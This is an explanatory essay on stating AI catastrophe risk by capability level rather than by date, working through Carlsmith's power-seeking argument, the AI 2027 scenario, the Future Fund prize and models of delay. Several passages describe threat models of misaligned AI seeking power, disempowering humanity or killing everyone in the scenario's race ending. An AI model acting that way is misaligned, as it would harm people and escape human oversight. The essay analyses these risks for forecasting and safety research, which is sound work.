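# Stating AI risk by capability level instead of by date

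## Two ways to state a risk from AI

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) state the risk in two ways. Some name a year and give the chance of a catastrophe before it. Others name a level of ability and give the chance of a catastrophe if AI reaches that level. The choice matters because nobody knows how fast AI will improve, so a warning that names a year can be right about the danger but wrong about the timing. Surveys and forecasting tournaments use both forms, and some AI companies promise to have specific safeguards in place if a model gains certain abilities.

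The sentences below differ only in form. The 10% is an invented figure.

- Dated forecast: "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100."
- Capability-conditional claim: "If AI comes to match people across most cognitive work, there is a 10% chance that it will cause a global catastrophe."
- Mixed claim: "If AI comes to match people across most cognitive work by 2070, there is a 10% chance that it will cause a global catastrophe."

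A dated forecast gives the probability of an event by a stated year. A capability-conditional claim gives the probability of harm if AI reaches a stated capability, whenever that happens. A mixed claim is conditional on both a capability and a date. The capability in these examples is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions differ.

In both conditional forms, the "if" part is the condition and the harm in the "then" part is the outcome. The conditional risk is the probability of the outcome if the condition holds. An arrival forecast is a separate estimate of when AI will reach the capability level, given as probabilities over possible dates. Anyone who gives a dated forecast of an AI catastrophe has to estimate both arrival and conditional risk, and then reports a single number that combines them, whereas a capability-conditional claim leaves arrival out.

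Suppose that AGI arrives in 2075. The mixed claim expired at the end of 2070, so its author can't be held to it. The capability-conditional claim applies from 2075 onward. The dated forecast applies throughout, and at the end of 2100 people can judge whether it came true. If AGI never arrives, the capability-conditional claim never applies, but people can still judge the dated forecast.

### An argument without a date

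*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, bases its analysis of the danger on an argument with two premises, neither of which gives a date. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first premise is an arrival claim, and the second is a capability-conditional claim that sets the conditional risk at 100% for the sake of argument.

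The three philosophers then ask how humanity might survive, and each answer denies one of the two premises. In two of the answers, the condition is never met, because scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful or because humanity bans the research. In the other two, extremely powerful systems appear but the outcome doesn't follow, because their goals keep them from doing such harm or because people can reliably detect and disable the systems that mean harm. This distinction is also useful outside the paper. A reader who thinks AI will stall and a reader who thinks it will turn out friendly are both optimists, but they reject different premises, so evidence against one view may not affect the other.

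By a failure to survive, Cappelen and colleagues mean extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. A world in which AI holds political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives does not count. "Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities needed to threaten survival in that sense. A single superhuman mind could have them, but Cappelen and colleagues also consider millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and of weapons. They therefore define the condition by the outcome, which works for sorting arguments but would be little help to someone trying to tell whether the claim applies to a new model.

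Cappelen and colleagues do set a time frame, "a few thousand years", and its length affects which objections matter. Some researchers hold that larger language models will not yield AGI because planning requires a new architecture, or that developers will run short of human text to train on. Those points are serious in a dispute about 2030, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that these objections may bear more on the coming decades than on millennia. A ban would have to hold for thousands of years to count as a way of surviving, which would be hard for any treaty. Without a specific year, the claim that AI will reach the stated capability level is easier to defend, and most of the dispute shifts to what happens afterwards.

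### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that AI smarter than people would be lethal to humanity, leave the date out on principle. They separate "easy calls and hard calls" in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, and call the arrival date a hard one. They do not explicitly say there that the outcome is an easy call, but they imply it by presenting the danger as already known.

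They follow the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in a 1939 letter. Szilard was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly, but he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years, though that would have been valuable to know.

Yudkowsky (2021) stated this view earlier in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected strong AI for about 2010. Moravec had extrapolated the growth of computing power, and he was almost exactly right about that, since supercomputers reached his predicted speed in 2008. But his date for AI was wrong. According to Yudkowsky, it also depended on how quickly people would learn about cognition and algorithms, and on how much computing power a given amount of such knowledge would require. Neither could be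 predicted by extending a graph, and not knowing either was enough to make the date wrong. "AGI eventually" seemed to him a much safer prediction, because brains show that the problem has a solution and researchers keep working at it. He notes that people had similarly foreseen heavier-than-air flight without foreseeing that it would come in 1903.

Recent forecasts support the claim that dates are hard to predict. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July of that year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped.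 Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself had all predicted progress that was too slow, while company leaders had predicted progress that was a little too fast.

Dates may be hard to predict, but a forecaster can partly correct errors that lean so consistently one way. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the company leaders expect within six months can be expected within six to 18 months.

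A larger gap in the argument is that the difficulty of predicting when powerful AI will arrive doesn't make its outcome easy to predict. Szilard was right that the bomb was possible and would matter. His success supports the premise that powerful AI will come, but has no bearing on the premise that it would destroy humanity. That outcome also seems to depend on several unknowns, including what goals the systems end up with and how well people can oversee them. Yudkowsky would answer that a few results are predictable whatever path leads to them, just as someone can make a strong claim that powerful AI will arrive without knowing how to build it. People who expect alignment or oversight to work disagree with him about whether catastrophe is one of those results.

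### AI 2027, a scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead puts dates on nearly everything. The scenario, published on 3 April 2025, starts with the AI of that year and runs through 2027. During 2027, AI companies fully automate coding, then automate AI research, and by the end of the year they have superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task. The scenario has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". In the race ending, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing The Guardian, in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

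*AI 2027* tells such a detailed story that its authors knew it was unlikely to come true as written. Eli Lifland, one of them, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that a vague account is more likely to be true but a specific one gives people a hypothesis to examine. The title is also easy to misread, because 2027 is the year a capability arrives and the harm comes later. Scott Alexander, another author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post of November 2026, lists several events that people date when they talk about AI "timelines", including the arrival of a given capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everybody's death, so two people who give the same year may mean events that are years apart.

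In AI 2027, the year 2027 was the team's mode, the single year in which they thought the capability was most likely to arrive. Their median, the year by which the probability reaches 50%, was later because they gave some probability to years far in the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median for the "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the scenario's dates because 2027 was still his mode and changing them would have been annoying.

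The forecast dates then moved later. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), which placed full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic, had already seized on the longer dates. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he told readers they could rest more easily and argued that the country had built its AI policy around an idea with no sound analysis behind it. Press reports made the shift look bigger than it was. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a clarification by the AI Futures Project, major newspapers had compared the old mode with the new medians.

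Lifland and Kokotajlo made a more systematic check in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. A July note raised the estimate to about 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, whereas "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to the people developing it, was only 17% of the prediction. The AI 2027 side answered that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figures. The disagreement matters because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and uplift is the measure closest to that.

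In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI reaches that milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Part of the reason for the change was faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their dates as "slightly shorter" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

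The large jump came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a different milestone from the automated coder, so the successive dates are not all for the same event.

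Outsiders can't easily judge how much weight the November revision deserves. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said the amount was hard to pin down. Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and suspects others of overreacting. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real research tasks AI can handle grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 had projected.

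All these revisions concern when superhuman AI will arrive. A critic could read the 2025 delay as good news about the danger, and the authors could read the 2026 reversal as an emergency, though neither would have learned much about what a superhuman AI would do. Kokotajlo gives separate figures for timing and danger. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, reports that he puts the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, and the chance that the present course ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 70%. The 70% figure assumes that the present course continues, but he doesn't tie it to a level of AI capability.

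Still, the dates let Lifland and Kokotajlo grade their own work, and let Marcus and Naam criticize it. Yudkowsky and Soares have no year to revise, so their critics have less to grade. The remaining questions are what the conditional form gains by leaving out the year and whether anyone could still show such a claim to be wrong.

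## Splitting a dated risk into an arrival forecast and a conditional risk

A standard rule of probability splits any dated forecast of an AI catastrophe into arrival and conditional risk. Let T be the deadline in the forecast. Write L for "AI reaches the stated level by T" and C for "the catastrophe happens by T". Then:

P(C) = P(L) × P(C | L) + P(not L) × P(C | not L)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(L) is the arrival forecast's value at a single date, and P(C | L) is the conditional risk. Their product is the risk from worlds where AI reaches the level by that date. The rest of the formula covers worlds where it doesn't. P(not L) is 1 minus P(L), and P(C | not L) is the chance that a weaker AI causes the catastrophe in those worlds.

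Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AGI arrives by then, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The dated risk is 6% (60% × 10%) plus 0.4% (40% × 1%), or 6.4%. People often leave out the 0.4%. Omitting it is harmless if only AGI could cause the catastrophe, but less so for a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, which a person might cause with help from a weaker system.

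The conditional risk in the formula, P(C | L), counts only catastrophes that happen by T, whereas a pure capability-conditional claim has no deadline. If AI reached the level in the last month before T, nearly all of the danger would come after T, and the dated forecast would leave it out. So P(C | L) can't be larger than the chance of a catastrophe at any time after the same arrival, and it may be much smaller.

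### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) works through a calculation of this kind. Its condition concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. The outcome in the calculation is an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be.

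He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the ones before it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
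| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

All six premises are dated "By 2070", but only the feasibility premise is a forecast of AI progress. Carlsmith based its 65% on his own view of where AI was heading, which he didn't argue for in the report, and he told readers with other forecasts to substitute their own number. The five later premises concern what happens once the systems are feasible. He gave the incentives premise 80%, rather than higher, because narrow, specialized tools might handle most tasks instead. He gave disempowerment 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of humans losing control of the world.

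Carlsmith says that his main arguments don't depend on when the systems arrive. He picked 2070 as a reminder that he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims are true. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) makes a closely related argument and replaces "By 2070" with "in the not-too-distant future".

Without the feasibility premise, the remaining five multiply to 7.9%. That is a mixed claim: given that APS systems become feasible by 2070, there is a 7.9% chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070. A reader who thinks feasibility by 2070 has only a 30% chance gets a dated risk of 2.4%, and one who puts it at 95% gets 7.5%. These two readers disagree by a factor of three about the dated risk and agree completely about how dangerous the systems would be. (The swap holds the later premises fixed, which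 is a simplification, since the year of arrival may itself affect the risk.)

The conditional risk also depends on the exact wording of the condition. Carlsmith's condition is that people *could* build the systems at an affordable price. If it also required strong incentives to build them, the 80% probability of those incentives would drop out of the calculation too, and the conditional risk would be 9.9%.

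Carlsmith regards his 5% as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, someone might release them by accident, or systems too weak to count as APS might seek power. Of these cases, only the last belongs in the formula's final term, which covers worlds where AI hasn't reached the level. The other two add to the risk in worlds where it has.

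In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises in that note, but a higher probability of APS systems being feasible by 2070 can't explain the whole change. Even if that were certain, his old figures for the other five premises would give 7.9%, and adding two percentage points for scenarios outside the argument would bring the total to just under 10%. He must therefore have raised his estimate of the conditional risk or his allowance for other scenarios. He may have come to think alignment was harder. He may also have expected the systems sooner within the period, which would leave more time before 2070 for things to go wrong.

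### A prize for changing either number

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its views on AI. Nick Beckstead supplied the starting probabilities, which he described as fair betting odds and as his own rather than the whole team's. He stated the arrival of advanced AI and its danger as separate propositions, each with its own thresholds for a $500,000 prize.

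| Proposition | Starting figure | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |
| Extinction or a drastically curtailed future through loss of control of AGI, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for an analysis that moved either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the conditional risk below 3% or above 75%. An entrant could therefore win by showing that AGI was much closer or further away than Beckstead thought, without addressing the danger. AGI here meant a world in which AI can do any human's job for $25 an hour or less, or a change of comparable size.

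Beckstead gave mostly different reasons for his arrival forecast and his estimate of the conditional risk. For arrival, he cited the computing power of the brain, continued progress in hardware and algorithms, and statistical priors that gave AGI a fair chance before he looked at any details. For the conditional risk, he relied largely on Carlsmith's analysis, though he thought its final number was perhaps somewhat low. He said he would probably update his estimate if someone convinced him that one of Carlsmith's premises deserved a much higher or lower probability.

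Beckstead's 15% and Carlsmith's 5% are estimates of different things, as *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay entered for the prize, pointed out. Carlsmith's figure includes the chance that the systems won't be feasible by 2070, and it counts only harm up to that year. Beckstead's assumes AGI by 2070 and sets no deadline for the catastrophe. If we assume the systems are feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's figure rises to 7.9%. Some of the remaining gap may come from catastrophes after 2070.

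Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute recombined Beckstead's arrival forecast and conditional risk. They assumed that the chance of AGI rises in a straight line from 20% in 2043 to 60% in 2100, which makes it about 39% by 2070. Multiplying that by the 15% conditional risk gives 5.8%. They listed this beside other people's estimates as a risk for 2070. But the 15% has no deadline, so the 5.8% is the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and that catastrophe follows at some point, possibly long afterwards.

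Probably nobody collected the large prizes, because FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's team resigned while the contest was open. Open Philanthropy, another grant-maker, ran a smaller successor in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants again estimated the chance of AGI by 2043 and, separately, the chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2070.

### What a missed date changes

If a forecaster names a year for AGI and that year passes without it, the arrival forecast has to change. The conditional risk should change only if the miss was more or less likely in a world where AGI would be safe than in one where it would be dangerous.

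If the miss was equally likely in both worlds, it isn't evidence about which one we are in, and the conditional risk stays the same. Beckstead put a 20% chance on AGI by 2043. If 2043 passes without it, about 19 points of the remaining 80% fall between then and 2070 on the straight-line assumption, so the chance of AGI by 2070 drops from 39% to 24%. With the conditional risk still at 15%, the combined risk drops from 5.8% to about 3.6%.

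Carlsmith's argument comes fairly close to this case, because his 65% estimate and his later premises have largely separate grounds. A shortage of computer chips, for example, would delay APS systems but would not be evidence for or against such systems seeking power once trained.

In other cases, the forecasts of arrival and danger depend on the same assumptions about how AI works. In AI 2027, AI speeds up AI research, which brings the dates forward. That speedup is also a reason to worry about the result because, as Carlsmith notes, fast progress leaves society less time to learn from smaller failures. If the dates slipped because AI turned out to be a poor researcher, the argument for danger would also be weaker.

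As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model of AI predicts both an arrival date and a high conditional risk, and an observer thinks the model is equally likely to be sound or unsound.

| | If the model is sound | If it is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a missed date | 30% | 80% |
| Conditional risk | 30% | 2% |

Before the date, the observer's conditional risk is half of 30% plus half of 2%, or 16%. The overall chance of a miss is 55%, with 15 points from the case where the model is sound and 40 from the case where it isn't. After a miss, the probability that the model is sound is therefore 15/55, or 27%. The new conditional risk is 27% of 30% plus 73% of 2%, or 9.6%. A second miss at the same odds would lower it to 5.5%. Further misses could never bring it below 2%, because that is the observer's estimate of the risk if the model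 is unsound.

If the predicted date had been correct instead, the same arithmetic would have raised the estimate from 16% to 24%. So someone who would have counted a correct date as support for the warning can't dismiss a wrong one as only an error in timing.

How much a missed date lowers the conditional risk depends on how often a sound model would miss. If dates are as hard to predict as Yudkowsky and Soares think, the example's 30% chance that a sound model misses should be higher, say 70%. A miss then lowers the conditional risk only from 16% to 15%, so the difficulty of predicting dates does defend a missed one. But a correct date would then raise the estimate only to 19%, because getting a date right is also weak evidence if it is largely a matter of luck.

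The arithmetic applies equally to people whose forecast dates were too late, such as the superforecasters who gave AI almost no chance of winning an olympiad gold medal by 2025. That miss should make them less sure of their low estimates of the danger if those estimates come from the same expectation of slow progress and limited capabilities. The miss matters much less if the estimates rest on something else, such as the difficulty of killing people who live in remote places.

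### Multiplying uncertain numbers

People who supply these probabilities are usually very unsure of them, and *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* objects to the whole method on that basis. The paper surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about the steps in Carlsmith's argument, given that someone has invented AGI and with no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. The paper then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied those answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations, and the geometric mean, an average that small values pull down sharply, was 1.6%.

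The effect arises because a high probability late in the chain can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1%, and adding a final step at 100% doesn't raise that. The essay's conclusion is that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, with a small chance (about 5% of the simulations) that it is 50% or more.

That is a useful picture of the uncertainty, but it doesn't follow that anyone should bet at 1.6%. The observer in the missed-date example thought the risk was equally likely to be 30% or 2%. The geometric mean of those is 7.7%, but about 16 in a hundred such situations would end in catastrophe, so the fair odds are the ordinary average, 16%. The essay acknowledges that the ordinary average of its simulations is much higher than 1.6%. In the comments on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what could justify setting odds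 by the geometric mean, and another replied that a version of it is a good default, with exceptions, for pooling the forecasts of equally informed people. That may be right for combining opinions, but working out one's own odds when several worlds are possible is a different task.

Carlsmith listed other problems with long chains, including that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. As a check, he compressed his argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of six. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argued that Carlsmith's framing could also bias everyone's estimates downward, because it is about avoiding a catastrophe when the real task may be to reach a state in which catastrophe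 is extremely unlikely.

Estimating risk from the ways humanity might survive, rather than from the steps to disaster, changes the direction of the likely error. Cappelen and colleagues list ways to survive, so that disaster requires every one of them to fail. Leonard Dung replied that the list may be incomplete, in which case the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle but doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. If the list of reasons to stay away already includes illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, the friend will rarely stay away for any other reason. Carlsmith's list of steps to disaster may instead underestimate the risk, which is why he calls his own figure a lower bound.

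Correlation is the more serious difficulty. If two premises each have a 50% chance of being true, multiplying gives a 25% chance that both are. But suppose both depend on one unknown fact, which is equally likely to go either way. If each premise has a 90% chance when the fact goes one way and a 10% chance when it goes the other, the chance that both are true is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%. If instead one premise has a 90% chance whenever the other has 10%, the chance that both are true is 9%, though each premise still has a 50% chance overall.

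The simulations in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* don't solve this, because they draw each step independently. The essay calls its method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Its example is that copying a human brain in software might make both AGI and alignment likely. Carlsmith tested low and high values for his premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Sampling from distributions narrowed the range, but he warned that this too missed some correlations.

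When asked directly for the chance of catastrophe given AGI, the survey's 42 respondents gave an average of 23.2%, while multiplying their average answers for the individual steps gives 18.7%. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Correlation may explain part of the gap, because multiplying the group's averages ignores any tendency for people who gave a high number for one step to give high numbers for the others. Respondents may also have been reluctant to give high answers to single steps, and the survey data can't separate the two effects.

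The formula already allows for correlation, provided that the conditional probability is estimated as if the earlier premises were true. In the example with the unknown fact, someone who learns that one premise is true should infer that the fact probably favours the other premise too, and raise that premise from 50% to 82%. Half of 82% is 41%, the right answer. The mistake was to multiply by 50%, which is the estimate of someone who hasn't yet learned that the first premise is true. Carlsmith names this as a bias in his own method, since it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe if the earlier premises had come true. To answer Beckstead's conditional question properly, a forecaster has to picture a world that has AGI by 2070, ask what must have been true about AI for that to happen, and only then estimate the danger.

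Guessing the total directly wouldn't remove the problem. Carlsmith points out that a single number can hide how many separate things have to happen before the conclusion comes true.

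## Why the risk at a given capability can depend on the year

Two AI systems with identical abilities could arrive under very different conditions. In one case, people might know much more about making AI safe, and hundreds of companies, rather than a handful, might be able to build the system. Carlsmith's calculation lets readers replace his forecast of when APS systems become feasible and keep his other five numbers, but doing so assumes the systems are equally dangerous whether people learn to build them in 2030 or in 2069. A capability-conditional claim without a date makes the same assumption about every year.

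### What changes while the world waits

If AGI comes later, safety researchers have more time. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The later dates would allow eight to 18 more years of progress in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics, and the number of people working on AI safety would probably keep growing. Governments and companies would also have years of practice with weaker AI. Forethought therefore expects a higher chance of avoiding an AI takeover on the later dates, though it calls the note rough.

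Waiting also allows more time for warning events, accidents that alarm people without being catastrophic. Such events often lead to regulation, which legislatures need time to draft and pass. A warning could backfire, though. If an accident led most countries to ban advanced AI, whichever government cared least about the ban might eventually build it.

Competition is the main reason to fear a late arrival of AGI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* held that the safest combination would be an early AGI followed by a slow "takeoff", the period between the first AGI and far more powerful systems. Two outsiders reconstructed the reasoning in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. The leading developers at the time were a few Western companies, most of which acknowledged the danger, and they could more easily agree to slow down than a larger group that included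 Chinese companies. *Are short timelines actually bad?* also lists a harder race with China among the possible downsides of delay.

OpenAI's argument also involves a "hardware overhang", a stock of cheap, powerful chips beyond what developers are already using for AI. If someone worked out how to build AGI during an overhang, its abilities could jump suddenly, and small groups with no safety staff might be able to copy it. A ban on large training runs could create an overhang, because chips would keep improving during the ban. But there could also be an overhang if AGI arrived early, when developers could still multiply their spending on chips.

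The two outsiders concede that a late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, so their case depends on late arrival making takeoff faster. Forethought agrees that a slow takeoff is safer, but expects one to be more likely if AGI arrives late. If each improvement in AI is hard to make, AGI will come late and progress after it will also be slow.

Forethought's strongest reason to doubt that AGI would be safer if it came later is that it might be a different type of AI. Current systems learn from human text and absorb a good deal about what people value. A later AGI might come from another method, such as training a system from scratch to win strategy games, and might be much harder to align.

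The calendar year may also matter less than how long people can study a finished system before they release it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes that safety research progresses moderately until AGI exists, then very rapidly for a few weeks or months because researchers can test the actual system. He assumes fast progress then continues for about another year before returns diminish. If he is right, an AGI built in 2030 and held back for a year could be safer than one built in 2035 and released at once.

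*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the same pause at an earlier and a later date. It finds that the later pause is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and what people learned in the earlier pause loses some of its value by the time they need it.

### McAleese's model of delay

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) takes superintelligence as the capability level and estimates how a year's delay in reaching it would change the total risk of existential catastrophe from AI and all other causes. He weighs the benefit of more time for safety research against the other dangers of waiting.

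McAleese starts with the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause such a catastrophe. He thinks it could be 90% or more without any safety work. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates AI risk for the whole century at 10%, allowing for a serious effort at safety. McAleese picks 50% as a very uncertain value in between, and supposes that each year of research removes one percentage point. He guesses that progress would be roughly linear, because extra researchers would speed it up but it would slow down as the easy problems ran out. On this schedule, the risk is 46% if superintelligence arrives in 2026 and 22% if it arrives in 2050.

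He weighs that gain against two kinds of danger, using figures from Ord's book *The Precipice*. "State risks", such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, build up for as long as the world is vulnerable to them. Together they add about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the risk that a year of research removes. If humanity faced no other dangers, it would lose little by waiting 1,000 years. "Step risks" come with a particular event, such as the invention of a dangerous technology. Superintelligence is itself a step risk. Ord's figures for the others, including engineered pandemics, combine to about 8% this century. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from these other risks, which is the strongest reason in the model to hurry.

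McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and may raise it if the other technologies are more dangerous or becoming so. This compares the sizes of the risks, but whether to delay depends on how fast they change. By his rule, delay is worthwhile if a year of it removes more AI risk than it adds elsewhere. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% is only 0.08 percentage points a year. Even if all of it fell within a nine-year delay, nine years of research would lower AI risk by more than that.

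The case for hurrying therefore holds only if safety research is much slower, or waiting much more dangerous, than McAleese assumes. Waiting could well be more dangerous than Ord's averages imply, since Bostrom and Forethought warn that AI just short of the final level might help people make biological weapons or set off a war between great powers. McAleese also thinks the overhang would probably make a late arrival more dangerous, but he leaves it out of his calculation.

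McAleese's results all depend on a guess that the conditional risk falls by one point a year. His model works out what would follow from that assumption, so it can't be evidence that the risk does fall.

The answer also depends on which harms of waiting are counted. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will die of ageing or disease if nothing changes. Waiting therefore does far more harm in his analysis than in McAleese's model, and in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best pause once AGI is available lasts only months or a few years. His optimal dates don't by themselves show how dangerous a superintelligence of 2040 would be, because they also reflect how much its benefits are worth to people who would otherwise die first.

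### Forecasts for five arrival periods

In *Forecasting thread* (2022), posted on two online forums, Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote AI 2027, collected readers' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI if AGI arrived before 2025, between 2025 and 2030, and so on. The table shows Lifland's own estimates and the probability he gave to AGI arriving in each period. The last two columns are invented to show what happens if AGI comes later or earlier than he expected.

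| AGI arrives | Risk | Lifland's weights | Later weights | Earlier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 2% | 50% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 10% | 30% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 65% | 8% |
| **Total risk** | | **50.45%** | **47.45%** | **56.1%** |

Each total is the sum of the risks multiplied by their weights. Moving AGI from probably after 2060 to probably before 2030 raises Lifland's total by less than nine points. No set of weights could take it below 45% or above 65%, because it is an average of his five answers. (His weights add up to 100%, so they leave no separate allowance for AGI never arriving.)

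Lifland thought the date mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". He gave a 10% chance that alignment would turn out to be fairly easy, in which case extra time would hardly matter. He gave another 20% to success through hard technical work, where extra time would help most. He gave a further 20% to success that also needed governments and companies to coordinate on slowing down. In that case, more time might bring more warning events, but it might also let developers who didn't care about alignment take the lead.

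About 40 accounts, including a few duplicates, answered each question, and many of their figures fell far more steeply than his. The thread also led to a Metaculus forecasting question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). The table applies the same three sets of weights to several of the answers and to the figures on the Metaculus page in November 2025, which appear to be the site's community forecast.

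| Forecaster | Risk in the five periods (%) | Total, Lifland's weights | Total, later weights | Total, earlier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95, 90, 75, 50, 50 | 61% | 53% | 78% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 73, 53, 41, 30, 28 | 35% | 30% | 45% |
| "aog" | 82, 68, 47, 25, 15 | 31% | 22% | 52% |
| "sbowman" | 25, 18, 15, 35, 45 | 32% | 39% | 21% |
| Quintin Pope | 7, 6, 5, 4, 4 | 4% | 4% | 5% |
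| Metaculus | 50, 50, 28, 16, 15 | 22% | 17% | 37% |

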